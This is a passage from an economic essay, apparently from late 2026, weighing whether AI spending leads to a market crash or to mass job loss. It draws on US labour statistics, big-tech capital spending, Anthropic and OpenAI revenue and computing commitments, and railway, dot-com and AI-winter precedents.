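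Robin Hanson takes the quiet labour market as a sign that AI has not changed much. He argues on Overcoming Bias that if AI made programmers much more productive, economists would expect total pay for programmers to rise noticeably, and it has not. The prediction depends on how much more software customers would buy. If each programmer produces twice as much but customers want only 50 per cent more, firms need a quarter fewer programmers. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that many firms had begun adapting to coding agents only about six months earlier and had not yet set their next yearly hiring plans.

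### Low unemployment in a shrinking labour force

American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in more than 57 years, and employers had 1.09 vacancies for each unemployed person. The article also reports that companies were slow to fill those vacancies, partly because of uncertainty about AI, and that young Americans were almost locked out of the labour market.

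The unemployment rate understates the weakness of the job market because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year. If all of those people had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6 per cent, much the same as a year earlier. Economists attribute the decline mainly to retirement and tighter immigration. The number of people who had given up looking because they believed there were no jobs fell by 120,000 in November to 328,000, when it should have risen if discouragement were the cause.

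About 1.9 million Americans, or 28 per cent of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). That share was normally about one-fifth just before the pandemic, and it is higher now partly because fewer people have recently lost their jobs. The long-term unemployed made up about 1.1 per cent of the labour force, compared with more than 4 per cent in 2010.

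Ford expected this kind of unemployment to spread from the groups that have always suffered most to nearly everyone. In November those groups still had higher rates, at 13.5 per cent for teenagers and 6.4 per cent for Black Americans, while the rates for men and women overall were both below 4 per cent, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

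The same article gives annualized output growth of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter. The Straits Times attributes strong demand mostly to consumer spending and business investment in AI. But wages rose by only 3 per cent in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years, while inflation was above 2 per cent and rising. Workers' purchasing power therefore rose by less than 1 per cent and may have fallen.

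Strong total spending alongside a record-low labour share resembles the economy that Hanson described to Ford. Such an economy could still be fragile if its spending depends on a small group. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated in early 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for about half of American consumer spending, the largest proportion since 1989. Household surveys suggest a much smaller proportion. If Zandi is right, a 10 per cent cut in spending by this group would reduce total consumption by about 5 per cent. These households also own most stocks, so a fall in the stock market could reduce consumer spending even if machines had not replaced any workers.

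### A crash without mass unemployment

Investors could end the AI boom while nearly everyone still had work, if they decided that AI companies would never earn enough to cover the cost of their chips and data centres.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion planned in January.

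A standard formula gives a rough idea of what they must earn. If a company invests an amount *K* that lasts *n* years and wants a return of *i* a year, it needs a yearly income of

*K* × *i* ÷ (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*)

after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. Suppose the equipment lasts six years on average and investors want 10 per cent. One year's investment of $730 billion then requires about $168 billion a year. If the companies invest the same amount every year for six years, they eventually need about $1 trillion a year.

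Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI, and chips that improve search results or advertisements earn money that is not counted as AI sales. Microsoft, for example, could earn enough to justify its investment. It plans to invest $170 billion in 2026, which would need to bring in about $39 billion a year on the same assumptions. Sales at Azure, its cloud computing business, rose by 48 per cent to $33.2 billion in the latest quarter, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). That is an increase of about $43 billion a year, although running costs take part of it.

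Tech companies' older businesses are becoming less able to pay for AI investment. Amazon's advertising sales grew by 11 per cent, their slowest pace since the company began reporting them separately in 2022, and its online stores grew by only 2 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has put more AI into its search engine, which has made search less profitable. Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in a single day after it reported its results.

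The companies have therefore turned to lenders and new shareholders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article also cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash their businesses bring in. Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

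In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the shares of AI companies looked especially expensive. In December it cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Debt makes a crash more dangerous because losses spread to banks, pension funds and other lenders.

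Two rough calculations show how much a crash might hurt the economy. If the four companies halved their investment, spending would fall by about $365 billion, or a little over 1 per cent of American output. The direct effect on output would be smaller because the companies buy many chips from abroad. If falling share prices also wiped out $15 trillion of household wealth, and people cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by $450 billion, or about 1.4 per cent of output. Job losses would then reduce spending further. This would be a serious recession, perhaps comparable to that of 2007–09, but governments have dealt with such recessions before.

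### Has AI revenue stopped growing?

In November 2026 Hanson wrote that AI companies' revenue from customers had "plateaued at levels far below what can justify current AI spending levels". He feared a market crash and large cuts in AI development.

| Company and measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion (April–June) | $17.0 billion (July–September) | +47% |
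| Anthropic, annualized revenue | $71 billion (end of September) | $81 billion (end of October) | +14% |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of September) | $50 billion (end of November) | About 0% |

Hanson's claim about growth is correct for OpenAI. Its sales stalled largely because customers were unimpressed by its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The company was almost 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. Two flat months after one disappointing model are weak evidence of a trend, especially as revenue had grown by about 50 per cent between the second and third quarters.

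Anthropic's revenue is still growing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell sharply, from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. The lower rate is equivalent to about 14 per cent a month. Annualized revenue also grew by about 14 per cent in October, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, so growth seems to have held steady after the slowdown. Even if OpenAI's revenue was flat that month, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 8 per cent.

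The growth comes from many customers. The number who had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, which makes that part less secure, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports. These customers probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

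Hanson's claim about size is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $131 billion a year, well below the $168 billion that one year of investment by the four largest spenders might require. The two companies also have heavy running costs. Competition may also keep prices low. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. So AI could be very useful to customers while the companies that built it lose money.

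### Promises that depend on growth

Anthropic has agreed to spend about $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $106 billion a year, 31 per cent more than the company's annualized revenue in October. At October's growth rate, revenue would reach that level in about two months. If sales stalled as OpenAI's did, Anthropic would owe more for computing every year than it earned.

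OpenAI is in a weaker position. It has promised to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly through 2030, that is about $185 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover losses of that size for over two years.

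Suppliers and customers are also investing in each other. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody has yet paid to use the AI. AMD, Broadcom, Google and other investors planned to invest a combined $26 billion in Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models.

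Such deals do no harm if users eventually pay enough to cover the spending. They become dangerous in a downturn, because a supplier can lose a customer and the value of its investment at the same time. Investors already treat the companies as linked. South Korea's main share index, which includes large memory-chip makers, fell 5.2 per cent in a day after the report on OpenAI's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

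However, investors are still funding AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share offering ever. The shares briefly fell below their starting price but were 45 per cent above it in early December. OpenAI's latest investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, although it had hoped for more.

### What happened after earlier crashes

British investors rushed into railways in the mid-1840s, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Companies never built many of the lines Parliament had approved. The network still grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850, because builders finished many lines they had begun during the boom.

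Construction in the United States suffered more from the panic of 1873, which began when the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after financing a railway it could not sell to investors. Companies laid more than 7,000 miles of new track in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875. The expansion later resumed, but they did not pass the 1871 figure again until 1881.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015. Yet the number of internet users worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, partly because the telecommunications companies' unused fibre made connections cheap.

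AI research has had its own funding collapses. The British government cut its support after a critical report in 1973, and the market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987. Progress was slow for years afterwards, and deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came only in 2012. These precedents are less encouraging than the railways, because the systems of the time could not do what their makers had promised. A crash caused by too much spending on a useful technology is easier to recover from than one caused by a technology that does not work. Judging by Anthropic's customers, a crash in the late 2020s would probably be caused mostly by overspending.

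AI chips may be worn out or obsolete after about five years, whereas railway track and fibre cables last for decades. If companies stopped buying chips and lost a fifth of their original stock each year, they would have 60 per cent of it left after two years. But if software efficiency doubled each year, those remaining chips would do 2.4 times as much work as the full stock did before. An explosion driven by software could therefore continue through a short crash, provided that companies kept using enough of their chips for research instead of selling all the capacity to customers.

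A crash could even help the companies that survive it. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term capacity. If a rival went bankrupt, its data centres would come onto the market and the price of computing should fall. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, before it sold its shares. That would cover roughly two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue.

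### Figures that would show either route beginning

Rising unemployment alone would not show that Ford's breakdown had begun, because every recession raises unemployment. In an ordinary recession, consumer spending, profits and investment usually fall together. But at first in Ford's breakdown, inflation-adjusted consumer spending should fall while output per hour and spending on automation keep rising, because firms would still gain from each job they replaced.

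Payroll data would also show firms laying off experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI, whereas so far firms have mainly hired fewer young ones. Long-term unemployment would rise among graduates in their thirties and forties. If it rose while employers in other fields still had many vacancies, the main problem would be retraining. If vacancies disappeared too, this would support Ford's claim that people who lose their jobs to machines have nowhere else to go.

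The price of renting computing power for short periods would give an early sign of the investors' route to a breakdown. In late 2026 it was higher than the price under long contracts, which suggests that chips were scarce. If it fell well below the long-term price, companies would probably have built more computing capacity than customers needed. Prices could also fall because chips had become cheaper to make, so the number of idle chips matters too.

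Cuts to investment plans can also mislead. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because demand had fallen. A stronger warning would be several companies cancelling orders while AI revenue was flat, or an AI company asking suppliers to let it delay promised payments. Failed funding rounds and rising interest rates on technology companies' bonds would show that investors were pulling back.

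Neither route would prevent a singularity unless it reduced the computing power and staff that AI companies devote to research, and companies seldom publish those figures. A company that needed cash could cut its research while its revenue and total chip use kept rising. Outsiders might then notice slower progress only when its next models came out late or improved less than earlier ones had.
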